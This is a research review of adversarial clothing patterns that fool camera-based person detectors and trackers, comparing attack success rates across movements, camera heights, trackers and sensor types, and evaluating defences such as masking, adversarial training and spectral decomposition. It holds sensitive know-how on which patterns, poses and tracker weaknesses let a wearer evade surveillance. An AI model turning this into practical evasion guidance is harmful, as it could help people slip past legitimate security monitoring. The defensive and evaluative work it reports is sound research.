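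Huang and colleagues tested camera height by moving a virtual camera in an arc over the figure from directly in front to directly behind, keeping it 10 metres away. AdvSerial's ASR was close to 100% up to 60 degrees above the horizontal, then fell to about 57% when the camera was almost overhead, where AdvTexture's stayed above roughly 75%. From above, the head and shoulders hide much of the torso, which carries the most effective part of AdvSerial's pattern, so AdvSerial loses more than a texture that is equally strong everywhere.

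With the camera behind the figure, on the far side of the arc, the simulated ASR was at least 95%. Real clothes did much worse from behind than the simulation predicted. When the team filmed people from all directions at three metres, the clothes for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most angles, but their ASR fell almost to zero in a few directions behind the wearer. The ASR of the clothes for YOLOv5 stayed above 80% from the front and sides but was also lower at some rear angles.

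The physical tests used an ordinary surveillance camera, 3 metres above the ground indoors and 5 metres outdoors. From a height of 5 metres, the camera looks down at 45 degrees on someone 5 metres away but at only about 9.5 degrees on someone 30 metres away, so "high-angle" describes the near views better than the far ones. As people walked over that range, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly gave them a confidence below 0.5. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR recognized them more reliably at close range than farther away.

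### Six kinds of movement

For the posture test, the team recorded ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, each with the full sequence of movements. They optimized the AdvSerial pattern against the smallest version of YOLOv5. A frame counted as a detection only if both the confidence and the IoU exceeded 0.5. The table gives the share of frames with a detection, so lower values mean better evasion:

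| Movement | Ordinary clothes | Naturalistic patch | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 75.42% | 8.42% | 14.36% | 8.73% |
| Rotation | 100% | 79.18% | 21.67% | 23.41% | 17.58% |
| Arm swing | 100% | 88.65% | 61.34% | 52.18% | 29.27% |
| Walking | 100% | 85.34% | 53.28% | 57.35% | 35.63% |
| Running | 100% | 82.51% | 48.93% | 41.76% | 15.82% |
| Sneaking | 100% | 72.86% | 16.75% | 12.48% | 7.54% |

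The detector never missed a person in ordinary clothes, so the misses in the other columns must come from the patterns.

Walking is the most important test for clothing worn on the street. It raised the detection rate from about 9% to 36% for AdvSerial and from 8% to 53% for AdvTexture. A slow turn, the movement used in the original tests of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, raised the rate to only 18% for AdvSerial and 22% for AdvTexture. Someone who judged AdvTexture on a turning person would therefore badly overestimate how well it hides a walking one.

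Comparisons between the designs need more caution than comparisons between movements within one column, because it's unclear whether YOLOv5 was the detector for the whole table. If it was, AdvTexture's detection rate of 8% is surprisingly low. Its published pattern was made for YOLOv2, and in a digital test by Cheng and colleagues it left YOLOv5's average precision (AP) at 90.72 out of 100.

The paper's main physical result, an ASR of 74.8% against YOLOv5, comes from 525 real images. The detector's mean confidence was 39.38% in those images and 84.30% in images of people in ordinary clothes. Weighting the six postures equally would give an ASR of about 81%, so the 525 images presumably include more of the difficult ones.

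### Covered patterns and visible limbs

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why arm swings and walking restore detection. The moving body hides parts of the pattern and breaks up the rest, as a deep fold would. The detector also gets information from the body's limbs and outline, which the pattern doesn't alter.

Cheng and colleagues provide good support for the first reason. They argue that the parts of an adversarial pattern usually depend on one another, so damage to one small part can disable the whole. To prevent this, they divided their pattern into blocks and erased 20% to 50% of them at random during optimization, so the rest had to work without them. They then had clothes made with this pattern and with AdvTexture, and filmed three people wearing them.

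| Condition | AdvTexture, ASR | Cheng and colleagues' pattern, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 100% | 100% |
| One hand in front | 77.1% | 100% |
| Both hands in front | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Full turn | 80.6% | 96.3% |

Both designs worked perfectly at three metres, yet two hands cost AdvTexture far more than the other pattern. The hands were equally visible in both cases. If the sight of the arms were the main problem, both designs should have suffered about equally. Most of AdvTexture's extra loss must come from the way the pattern responds to being covered. (Each figure comes from about a hundred frames per garment, averaged over a dress and two kinds of shirt.)

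No comparable test isolates the second reason. One could film the same arm swing in plain sleeves and then in patterned ones, but the patterned sleeves would also increase the area covered by the adversarial pattern.

Running doesn't fit either explanation well. It moves the limbs faster and farther than walking, but the detector found runners in AdvSerial clothes less than half as often as walkers. AdvReal and AdvTexture also did better on runners, although by a smaller margin, and the adversarial T-shirt worked best on runners among the three poses tested. Huang and colleagues group running with the "relatively static or moderate" movements, a label that suits the results but doesn't describe running well. The position of the arms seems to matter more than how vigorous the movement is. Runners keep their elbows bent, so perhaps their arms cover less of the torso's pattern or reveal less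 of the usual outline.

### Missed frames and broken tracks

A tracker links the detector's boxes into one path per person. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that hiding someone in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers that person's identity later. Some trackers can bridge a short gap in detections by predicting where the person will reappear.

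In a simulated street crossing with a camera 4.5 metres up, AdvSerial's longest run of missed frames had a median of about 11 and a maximum of about 29. At 25 frames a second, 11 frames are less than half a second. The team then tested four trackers that depend on detection to different degrees:

| Tracker | Tracking failures, ordinary clothes | AdvReal | AdvSerial | Longest gap, ordinary clothes | Longest gap, AdvSerial |
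|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | 7.69% | 28.62% | 56.72% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 61.47% | 89.46% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.62% | 36.92% | 29.23% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 4.62% | 6.15% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSort, which matches new boxes to existing paths by position and appearance, had the longest gap, about three seconds at 25 frames a second. ByteTrack matches low-confidence boxes in a second round, so a pattern that pushed confidence only slightly below the usual threshold might not defeat it. AdvSerial evidently pushed it lower. These gaps are longer than the runs of missed frames at the simulated crossing, perhaps partly because the tests differed. Trackers also tend to need several detections in a row before they start a new path, so an isolated detection may not end a gap.

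QDTrack did much better. Huang and colleagues credit its use of appearance over time, but its standard version is also built on Faster R-CNN, to which patterns for YOLO models transferred poorly in their test. The clothes barely affected SiamRPN++ because it uses no detector. It receives a box around the person in one frame and looks for a similar patch in the next. In an automatic system, a detector usually supplies the first box, so AdvSerial could prevent such a tracker from starting, but it probably wouldn't help someone the system was already following.

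A pattern can also disrupt tracking without hiding anyone. *PapMOT* (2025) describes a printed patch that makes a tracker assign a pedestrian a new identity within 30 frames. In Huang and colleagues' test, AdvReal broke DeepSort's paths about 22 times on average, compared with five for AdvSerial, although AdvReal's longest gap was shorter, at 39 frames.

### Detail lost during the exposure

Fast movement changes the picture in another way. A camera collects light for a short time in each frame, and anything that moves meanwhile leaves a smear. If a surface moves at speed v during an exposure of length s, the smear is L = vs long. Its effect on a striped pattern, with stripes at right angles to the movement, is easy to calculate. When one light and one dark stripe together measure P, the blur multiplies their contrast by

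$$C = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi L/P)}{\pi L/P}\right|$$

If an arm moves at 3 metres a second during an exposure of 1/50 of a second, the pattern on its sleeve smears by 6 centimetres. Stripes that repeat every 20 centimetres keep about 86% of their contrast, those that repeat every 10 centimetres keep 50%, and those that repeat every 6 centimetres blur into a uniform colour. On the chest of someone walking sideways at 1.4 metres a second, the smear is 2.8 centimetres, and stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres keep 88%. The same exposure can therefore leave the front of a shirt almost intact and erase much of the pattern on its sleeves. Stripes parallel to the movement keep their contrast in both cases.

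Hou, a computer science student at Wuhan University, led the work on *FAB-Attack* (ACM Multimedia, 2025), which addresses the two problems together in a "fabric-aware" attack on person detectors under motion blur. Xu and colleagues had already applied random blur to the whole person when they optimized the adversarial T-shirt, but a single blur can't represent a still chest beside a fast-moving forearm. That requires modeling how each part of the garment moves during the exposure.

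The effect of blur also depends on resolution. The camera in the AdvSerial tests covers a width of about 19 metres at a distance of 10 metres, ignoring lens distortion, so each of its 1,920 columns of pixels covers 1 centimetre. If the software shrinks the frame to a width of 416 pixels, each column covers 4.6 centimetres, and the 6-centimetre smear is little more than one pixel long. Shrinking the frame has already removed most of the detail that the blur would remove. At 3 metres, the same smear is more than four pixels long. Blur should therefore damage a pattern most when it is close to the camera and in dim light, when cameras lengthen the exposure.

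Huang and colleagues filmed the approach to the camera in good and poor light, and the detectors lost the wearer at shorter distances in poor light. But they also lost people in ordinary clothes 2 to 5 metres sooner, and dim pictures contain more noise as well as more blur, so the effect of blur alone is unknown. The running results suggest that blur was not the main reason movement restored detection in their posture test. Runners' clothes should have been more blurred than walkers' under the same camera settings, but the detector found the runners less often.

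## Defences and other sensors tested against full-coverage clothes

Most of the success rates so far are for standard detectors working from ordinary video. An operator could protect the detector against adversarial patterns, or add a camera that doesn't record printed colours. Researchers have tried both, but have tested most defences only on small patches.

### Masking, limiting features and retraining

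Masking defences look for suspicious regions in an image and hide or smooth them before the image reaches the detector. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for steep changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Jedi looks for high entropy, meaning areas whose pixel values are hard to predict. SAC and NAPGuard each use a neural network trained on examples of patches.

Other defences work inside the detector, which converts the image into grids of numbers called features. Adversarial patches tend to produce unusually large features, so Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) limits how large features can be.

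Adversarial training changes the detector itself:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step looks within the set of permitted changes Δ for the change δ to a training image x that most increases the detector's error L, given the correct boxes y. The outer step adjusts the detector's weights θ to reduce that error. Most research has limited Δ to faint noise, such as a change of 4/255 of the brightness range in each pixel.

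The results depend heavily on whether the pattern's designer knew about the defence. In an adaptive test, researchers optimize the pattern against the detector with its defence in place. A defence that works only in non-adaptive tests may fail once attackers know about it.

### When the pattern covers most of the body

Masking works best when enough of the person remains visible after the software hides the pattern. If the pattern covers a shirt and trousers, an accurate mask hides most of the person too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with patches. With larger patches, the defences located the patch more accurately, but the detector found people less reliably.

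An adversarial pattern's size seems to matter more against defences than its design. When Zheng and colleagues pasted AdvTexture onto people as an ordinary patch, the masking defence NutNet raised average precision (AP) from 44.41% to 80.16%. They left tests on printed clothes to future work.

A defence's masks can also hide people in harmless clothes from the detector. In a digital test from *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, SAC lowered the AP for figures in random patterns from 88.52% to 48.46%.

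FNC makes no assumption about the size of the pattern, but it also failed against a larger patch. With a patch of the usual size, it kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 53%, compared with 37.30% without a defence. With an adaptive patch 1.5 times as wide and tall, the protected detector did no better than the unprotected one.

### Nine defences tested on real clothes

The same paper reports a physical test of nine defences. Two people turned in front of a camera in a shirt and trousers whose designers had taken defences into account. The table gives the share of images in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer:

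| Defence | How it works | Wearer missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | trains on faint noise | 64.84% |
| IDBD | masks regions by entropy and brightness changes | 69.53% |
| UDF | adds a specially trained frame around the image | 81.25% |
| LGS | smooths steep brightness changes | 82.81% |
| Jedi | masks high-entropy regions | 87.50% |
| APE | finds and limits unusual features | 94.53% |
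| SAC | masks patches found by a network | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | masks patches found by a network | 96.09% |
| FNC | limits large features | 98.44% |

The abstract gives 96.06% for the unprotected detector. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 128 images, so the two best defences differ by only six images. SAC and NAPGuard scored exactly the same as no defence, which suggests that their networks didn't detect the clothes as patches at all.

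Most defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on. From the front, the clothes' success rate was above 80% under every defence. Adversarial training became less effective at longer distances, probably because the detector trained this way is worse at finding small objects.

It did much better against clothes designed without defences in mind, missing the wearer in 5.47% of images. On the same clothes, LGS and IDBD missed the wearer in about a quarter of images, and SAC and NAPGuard again made no difference.

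### PBCAT: training on small patches and faint noise

Adversarial training came out best even though it had prepared the detector only for faint noise. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, added visible patches to the training. (They are a different group from the designers of UV-Attack.)

Training a detector on larger patches can make it worse at detecting people in patterned clothes. When researchers doubled the width of the training patches in one version of their method, AP against AdvTexture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a large patch destroys so much information about the object that the detector can't learn from the image.

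PBCAT therefore keeps the strong changes small and adds weak ones everywhere:

1. For about half of the objects in a training image, the software chooses a square at a random position in the object's box. The side of the square is about 28% of the box's diagonal.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where changing the pixels would affect the detector's error most.
3. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64/255 of the brightness range, and all pixels in the image by up to 4/255.
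4. It trains the detector to find the objects despite these changes.

In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the large square is about 63 pixels wide, and the half that the software keeps covers 10% of the box. The detector therefore never trains on anything resembling a patterned outfit. It still copes with such outfits much better than detectors trained in other ways. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN in digital tests, where higher values mean a better defence:

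| Training | No adversarial pattern | Cardboard patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only | 92.5% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 92.5% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The tests were adaptive, which makes these good results, although the detector's AP on both outfits is still more than 30 points below its score without an adversarial pattern. Training on small patches alone gave only 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT. Adding faint noise raised these to 24.9% and 19.5%, and choosing the most sensitive squares provided the rest of the improvement. (Some of the paper's tables give 63.3% instead of 60.2% for the complete method on AdvTexture.)

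The protection was less consistent on other detectors. FCOS reached 55.1% against AdvTexture but 26.0% against AdvCaT, while the transformer-based DN-DETR reached 16.8% against AdvTexture and 56.8% against AdvCaT. The physical evidence is four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes made to fool unprotected detectors. Li and colleagues report that the PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, but they give no count.

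### Spectral decomposition: finding strong contrast at several scales

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) combined masking with adversarial training in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They noticed that the cardboard patch and AdvTexture have stronger contrast at most scales than ordinary parts of photographs. Their defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), detects areas with this stronger contrast and blurs them.

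ASD uses a wavelet transform, which measures how strongly brightness varies at each scale and in each place. It first converts the image to greyscale, with brightness from 0 to 1, and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If the top row of a block is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the transform computes

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$$

$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

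A is a coarse version of the block. The three D values compare right with left, bottom with top, and one diagonal with the other. ASD combines them into a single intensity:

$$F = \sqrt{(D^h)^2 + (D^v)^2 + (D^d)^2}$$

If a shirt has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between brightness 0.2 and 0.8, then in each block a and c are 0.2 and b and d are 0.8. D^h is therefore 0.6, the other two differences are 0, and F is 0.6. This is well above the threshold of 0.17, so ASD marks the region as suspicious. If the stripes had brightness 0.45 and 0.55, F would be 0.1 and ASD would not mark them.

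The first level can miss wider stripes. If they are two pixels wide and line up with the blocks, every block has uniform brightness and F is 0. The second level repeats the calculation on the A values, which are 0.4 for dark blocks and 1.6 for light ones, and gives F = 1.2. The value of a uniform area doubles at each level, so the threshold also doubles, to 0.34 here. The third level covers 8 × 8 pixel areas.

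At each level, the software averages F over neighbouring positions to reduce noise, then applies the threshold. It then combines the marked regions from all levels and blurs them in the original image. Blurring probably suits full-coverage clothes better than blacking out the region, because it removes fine detail but leaves much of the person's outline and general colouring.

The right number of levels depends on the wearer's distance. A pattern covers more pixels when the wearer is close, so its contrast shifts to coarser scales. But when the wearer is far away and appears small, a coarse level may pick up the person's own outline and blur the whole person. ASD therefore prepares four versions of the image, using zero, one, two and three levels. It runs the detector on each and merges the boxes with non-maximum suppression.

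Bold ordinary clothes also trigger the blurring. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because a detector doesn't need the details of a shirt to recognize a person. On ordinary pedestrian photographs, AP was 96.12% with ASD and 95.96% without it. On COCO's 80 object categories, a stricter average of AP fell from 0.374 to 0.349.

### Why spectral masking needs adversarial training

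A designer who knew about ASD could keep a pattern's contrast below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a detector already trained on faint noise. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the intensity at level i changes by at most 2^i ε, and conclude that a pattern with low wavelet values must also be faint.

The proof only works in the other direction. It shows that faint changes produce small wavelet values, but small wavelet values don't require faint changes. Dyeing a white shirt evenly grey changes every pixel considerably and produces almost no contrast within the shirt. The case for combining the two methods therefore depends on the experiments, which are fairly convincing. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN in adaptive digital tests:

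| Attack | No defence | ASD alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard patch | 36.99% | 58.78% | 55.46% | 88.00% |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 8.93% | 60.16% | 9.59% | 62.04% |
| AdvTexture | 0.21% | 15.86% | 29.08% | 70.08% |
| AdvCaT | 0.32% | 4.71% | 39.59% | 54.64% |

ASD provides nearly all the protection against the T-shirt pattern, while adversarial training provides most of it against AdvCaT, whose few camouflage colours limit its contrast. Neither works well alone against AdvTexture, but together they reach 70.08%. Adversarial training probably forces the pattern to use stronger contrast, which ASD can then detect. Measurements of patterns optimized against the trained detector support this, at least for the cardboard patch, whose contrast also rose above that of ordinary images at the coarsest scale.

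ASD's advantage was smaller on YOLOv8. Its average AP over the four attacks was 57.81%, compared with 53.14% for LGS combined with the same adversarial training, and LGS did better on AdvCaT. The paper reports that ASD beat earlier methods by 10.15 points, but that figure compares it with adversarial training alone.

The physical test used the original videos of people turning in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. The full defence reached 100% AP on both, but the clothes were made to fool an unprotected Faster R-CNN, and adversarial training alone reached 99.01% and 100% respectively. ASD alone reached 85.94% on AdvTexture but only 18.95% on AdvCaT. The videos therefore show that an operator can defeat existing clothes, but they provide little evidence about clothes whose designers know about ASD.

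The full defence takes 56.8 milliseconds per image on an RTX 3080 graphics card, compared with 22.5 for the detector alone. With a single version of the image, it takes 23.3 milliseconds, but AP against the cardboard patch drops from 88.00% to 78.91%.

ASD with adversarial training scored about ten points higher than PBCAT against AdvTexture and two points lower against AdvCaT. The two studies optimized their attacks separately, so the two-point difference may not mean much. Zhang and colleagues combined ASD with a detector trained only on faint noise, and combining it with a PBCAT detector might work even better.

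### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat radiation instead of reflected light. Zhu and colleagues note that patterns designed for visible light don't show up properly in thermal images. A thermal detector should therefore find someone in AdvTexture or AdvCaT about as easily as someone in ordinary clothes, although neither of the two thermal studies here tested those designs.

Other clothes are designed to change the wearer's heat image. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* reports that YOLOv9 missed people wearing such clothes in 80.11% of images indoors and 76.85% outdoors, compared with 7% to 8% for people in ordinary clothes. The volunteers turned on the spot 3 to 7 metres from the camera. The effect weakens in hot weather, when the camera has smaller temperature differences to record. The clothes also look ordinary in visible light, so a normal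 camera beside the thermal one would probably detect the wearer.

The outfit that Zhu and colleagues designed to fool both visible and thermal cameras had a physical success rate of 71.0%, compared with about 14% for ordinary clothes. Three detectors that merge visible and thermal information missed the wearer in 73.5% to 79.2% of image pairs, while YOLOv11, run separately on each image, missed the wearer in 61.2% of visible images and 64.4% of thermal ones.

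If a system accepted a detection from either camera, it would miss the wearer only when both failed. That could happen in at most 61.2% of cases, and in about 39% if the failures were independent (0.612 × 0.644). In digital tests, clothes designed against one of the merging detectors succeeded at most 1% of the time against the separate YOLOv11 pair. Adding a thermal camera therefore seems most useful if each camera has its own detector and the clothes' designer hasn't prepared for that arrangement.

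### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness has changed by a set proportion, so the camera doesn't record complete pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation in which the brightness has to rise by about 22% or fall by about 18%. A motionless person in steady light produces almost no signals, while a moving person produces them wherever light and dark areas pass across the sensor.

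They tested clothes designed specifically for this kind of camera. The table gives the share of short event sequences in which the detector missed the wearer:

| Confidence threshold | Adversarial clothes, indoors | Adversarial clothes, outdoors | Ordinary clothes, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 46.0% | 0% to 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 21.6% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

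Lowering the threshold did not solve the problem, because AP for the adversarial clothes indoors was 0.0% at every threshold. The extra boxes must have been mostly wrong or badly placed. The detector was also weak on people in ordinary clothes, with an AP of only 9% to 19%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower success rate outdoors to changing light and more complex backgrounds. They made the garments from printed paper, which folds differently from fabric, so the results are weak evidence of how well cloth versions would work.

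They didn't test colour patterns designed for ordinary cameras. Unlike a thermal camera, an event camera would register the strong contrasts in a texture such as AdvTexture as the wearer moved, but it is unknown whether those signals would confuse the camera's detector.

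## Why the same clothes score differently in different studies

Several teams have tested AdvTexture and AdvCaT, and their results disagree about which of the two works better. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) from digital tests:

| Test | Detector | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (2023), IoU threshold 0.5 | Faster R-CNN | 99.98% | 99.52% |
| Same test, IoU threshold 0.1 | Faster R-CNN | 21.73% | 99.21% |
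| Zhou and colleagues, cameras 40 to 70 degrees up | YOLOv3 | 80.7% | 40.8% |
| Wang, Long and colleagues, AdvTexture printed once | YOLOv5 | 39.1% | 73.6% |
| Same test, AdvTexture tiled over the clothes | YOLOv5 | 96.9% | 73.6% |

AdvCaT does far better than AdvTexture in two rows and far worse in two others. The test conditions explain some of these differences, but several conditions changed at once between studies.

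### Boxes in the wrong place

Suppose the wearer's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector draws a 250 × 300 pixel box that completely contains it. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 20,000/75,000 ≈ 0.27. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the image counts as a successful attack, although a viewer would see a box with a person in it. At a threshold of 0.1, it counts as a detection. When the detector's box contains the true one, the IoU is the ratio of their areas, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects any box with more than twice the true box's area, while 0.1 accepts boxes with up to ten times the area.

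Hu and colleagues (2023) chose 0.1 for this reason. The usual 0.5 makes sense in photographs of crowds, where a looser threshold could credit the detector with a box that belongs to someone else. They scored the same patterns at four thresholds, and the differences between the scores reveal how well the detector's best box fitted the wearer:

| Highest IoU of any box with a confidence of at least 0.5 | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
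|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 1.44% of images | 95.18% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 20.29% | 4.03% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 65.32% | 0.19% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 12.93% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 or more | 0.02% | 0.48% |

The detector nearly always drew a confident box somewhere on or around a person wearing AdvTexture, but usually drew none for AdvCaT. At a threshold of 0.1, even the cardboard patch, tiled over the clothes, beat AdvTexture, scoring 72.27%. The paper's main text describes the remaining boxes as too large, while its supplement describes boxes inside the wearer's outline. Either kind would probably alert a security system.

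Tests on other detectors suggest that this weakness is specific to textures optimized against Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv3, Zhou and colleagues measured 76.9% for AdvTexture at an IoU threshold of 0.01 and 82.3% at 0.5. On YOLOv2, Huang and colleagues measured 40.00% at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. When they tested the YOLOv2 texture on Faster R-CNN, its score rose only from 15.62% at 0.1 to 20.38% at 0.5. It isn't clear why optimizing against Faster R-CNN would displace boxes instead of removing them.

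AdvTexture's best physical result may depend largely on the IoU threshold used to score it. Hu and colleagues (2022) made four shirts, and the one for Faster R-CNN had the highest mean ASR, 0.930, at a threshold of 0.5. If the detector misplaced its boxes on real people as often as on rendered ones, most of that success would disappear at a threshold of 0.1. Nobody appears to have rescored the videos at the lower threshold.

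Almost any clothing looks adversarial when the overlap threshold for counting a detection is very strict. At a threshold of 0.9, YOLOv2 "missed" 98.86% of figures wearing a plain white pattern in Huang and colleagues' test, and 95.43% of those wearing AdvTexture. The detector still found most of the figures in white, but its boxes didn't fit closely enough to count.

### Cameras above the wearer

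The IoU threshold can't explain why AdvTexture did so much better than AdvCaT in Zhou and colleagues' test, since it hardly affected either score. Camera height is a more likely cause. The original AdvCaT videos came from a camera that pointed almost straight at the wearer's chest, while Zhou and colleagues' virtual camera pointed steeply down from 4 metres away. If they measured the angle from a point 1 metre above the ground, the camera was 3.6 to 4.8 metres up.

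Wang, Long and colleagues tested lower angles and found that AdvCaT's effect had already disappeared at 15 degrees:

| Camera angle above the horizontal | AdvCaT | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| 15° | 20.5% | 22.7% |
| 25° | 15.2% | 17.8% |
| 30° | 15.1% | 16.4% |

In Zhou and colleagues' test, AdvCaT's score rose again with height, from 21.0% at 40 degrees to 58.2% at 70. Even the weakest design scored much higher at steep angles, so the rise probably doesn't mean that AdvCaT's pattern had started working again. A "naturalistic" patch scored within two points of AdvCaT at every elevation. AdvTexture's score rose from 67.1% to 91.7%, but its lead over the weakest design shrank from about 60 points to 39.

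AdvTexture's advantage plausibly comes from an optimization that included no body or camera position. Every crop of the cloth had to work, and the view from above is just another crop. AdvCaT's optimization varied the viewing direction around the figure, but its paper doesn't mention varying the camera's height.

The detector and the re-implementation may also have contributed. Zhou and colleagues used YOLOv3, a confidence threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a walking figure and simulated cloth. The detector alone shouldn't have hurt AdvCaT, because its designers' own YOLOv3 pattern worked well in their digital test. But their Faster R-CNN pattern transferred poorly to YOLOv3, so if the pattern that Zhou and colleagues tested was poorly optimized for YOLOv3, the result would look much like an effect of camera height. Zhou and colleagues report using the official code and optimizing against YOLOv3,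 and the results at lower angles also point to height, so I think the camera's height caused most of the drop. Testing one fixed AdvCaT print from several heights, with everything else unchanged, would isolate the effect of height.

### One name, several different prints

AdvTexture scored 39.1% in Wang, Long and colleagues' test with a piece of its pattern placed once on the clothes, and 96.9% with that piece repeated over the whole outfit. The repeated version is much closer to the original design, which covers whole garments. The cardboard patch scored 12.6% when used once, about the same as random camouflage, and 62.1% when repeated.

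The measured advantage of AdvTiles therefore depends on how much of the clothing AdvTexture covers. AdvTiles reached 97.5%, which is 58 points above a single piece of AdvTexture but only 0.6 points above the tiled version. That 0.6-point difference is smaller than the variation the paper reports for tiled AdvTexture. The comparisons by distance and angle appear to use the single piece, so they don't show how well a full AdvTexture outfit would have done.

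The paper doesn't state its IoU threshold, but its precision scores (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) limit how far a looser threshold could lower the ASR. For every 1,000 wearers in tiled AdvTexture, the detector found 31. At a precision of 63.4%, it must have drawn about 49 boxes, 18 of them wrong. Even if a looser threshold turned all 18 into detections, the ASR would drop only from 96.9% to about 95%. The same calculation gives about 76 wrong boxes for AdvTiles and 305 for the tiled version of AdvReal, whose ASR could drop from 97.2% to about 67%. These calculations assume one person per image, and AdvTiles' precision varied considerably between runs.

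Huang and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 40.00% for AdvTexture on YOLOv2, while the original T-shirt had a mean ASR of 0.743 on real people. They made the patterned area the same for every design and rendered the figures from random viewpoints against roadside backgrounds, and any of these changes could have lowered the score. Poor re-optimization can't be the reason, because they used the published pattern.

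Scores also depend on which detector the print targets, because AdvTexture produces a different print for each one. In Huang and colleagues' test, the print for YOLOv2 had little effect on the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, which still found 95% to 97% of the figures. Zhou and colleagues found that AdvTexture evaded YOLOv8 in 55.0% of frames, but their print targeted YOLOv3 and their cameras were much higher, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

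### From single frames to whole videos

Zhou and colleagues' printed outfit evaded YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames. If every frame were independent, the chance of evading the detector in 30 frames in a row would be

$$0.862^{30} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1%. At the 60 frames per second they recorded, that is only half a second. For a complete clip of 180 frames, the chance would be about 2 in a trillion. In fact, the wearer went undetected in 39.6% of the clips. Independent frames could produce that rate only if the detector missed the wearer in 99.5% of them.

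The failures must therefore cluster. By this measure, a three-second clip gave the detector about as many chances as six independent frames, since 0.862⁶ ≈ 0.41. There are two possible reasons, and they lead to very different predictions for longer videos:

- Misses and detections may simply come in runs. A clip ten times as long would then give the detector about 60 chances instead of six, and the wearer would almost never get through it undetected.
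- The outfit may work throughout some clips and fail repeatedly in others, because the team filmed from 12 directions. The rate could then stay near 40% in longer clips, provided the wearer keeps the same angle to the camera.

The published averages don't show whether the clothing works from most directions or only from a few favourable ones. Someone walking past a real camera changes their angle to it, so a high success rate from only a few directions would offer limited protection.

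Two outfits with very different frame averages can also have the same whole-video rate. AdvCaT evaded the detector in 40.8% of simulated frames, and the printed outfit made without sequence-level optimization did so in 71.3% of real frames, but each stayed undetected throughout only 4.2% of videos. AdvTexture's whole-video rate in simulation was 36.8%, close to the complete printed outfit's 39.6%, although AdvTexture's frame average was more than five points lower. These comparisons aren't exact because the simulated videos were somewhat longer than the real clips.

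### Few wearers and many similar frames

The main physical tests differ in almost every setting:

| Clothes | Wearers | Movement | Camera height | Distance | Confidence threshold | IoU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 3 | slow turn | 1.38 m | 2 m | average over 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| AdvCaT | 3 | slow turn | 1.55 m | 3 m | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues' outfit | not stated | walking | 2.5 to 3 m | 3 m at the start | 0.3 | 0.1 |
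| AdvSerial, posture test | not stated | six movements | 3 m and 5 m | not stated | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No two studies use the same pair of thresholds. The wearers also resemble one another. They were 21 to 26 years old in the AdvTexture test, and 25 to 27 and almost equally tall in the AdvCaT test. Another outfit, used to test nine defences, had only two wearers.

The number of frames makes these samples look larger than they are. AdvCaT's 85.94%, for example, comes from 192 frames, 32 from each of six videos. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent frames they are worth:

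$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

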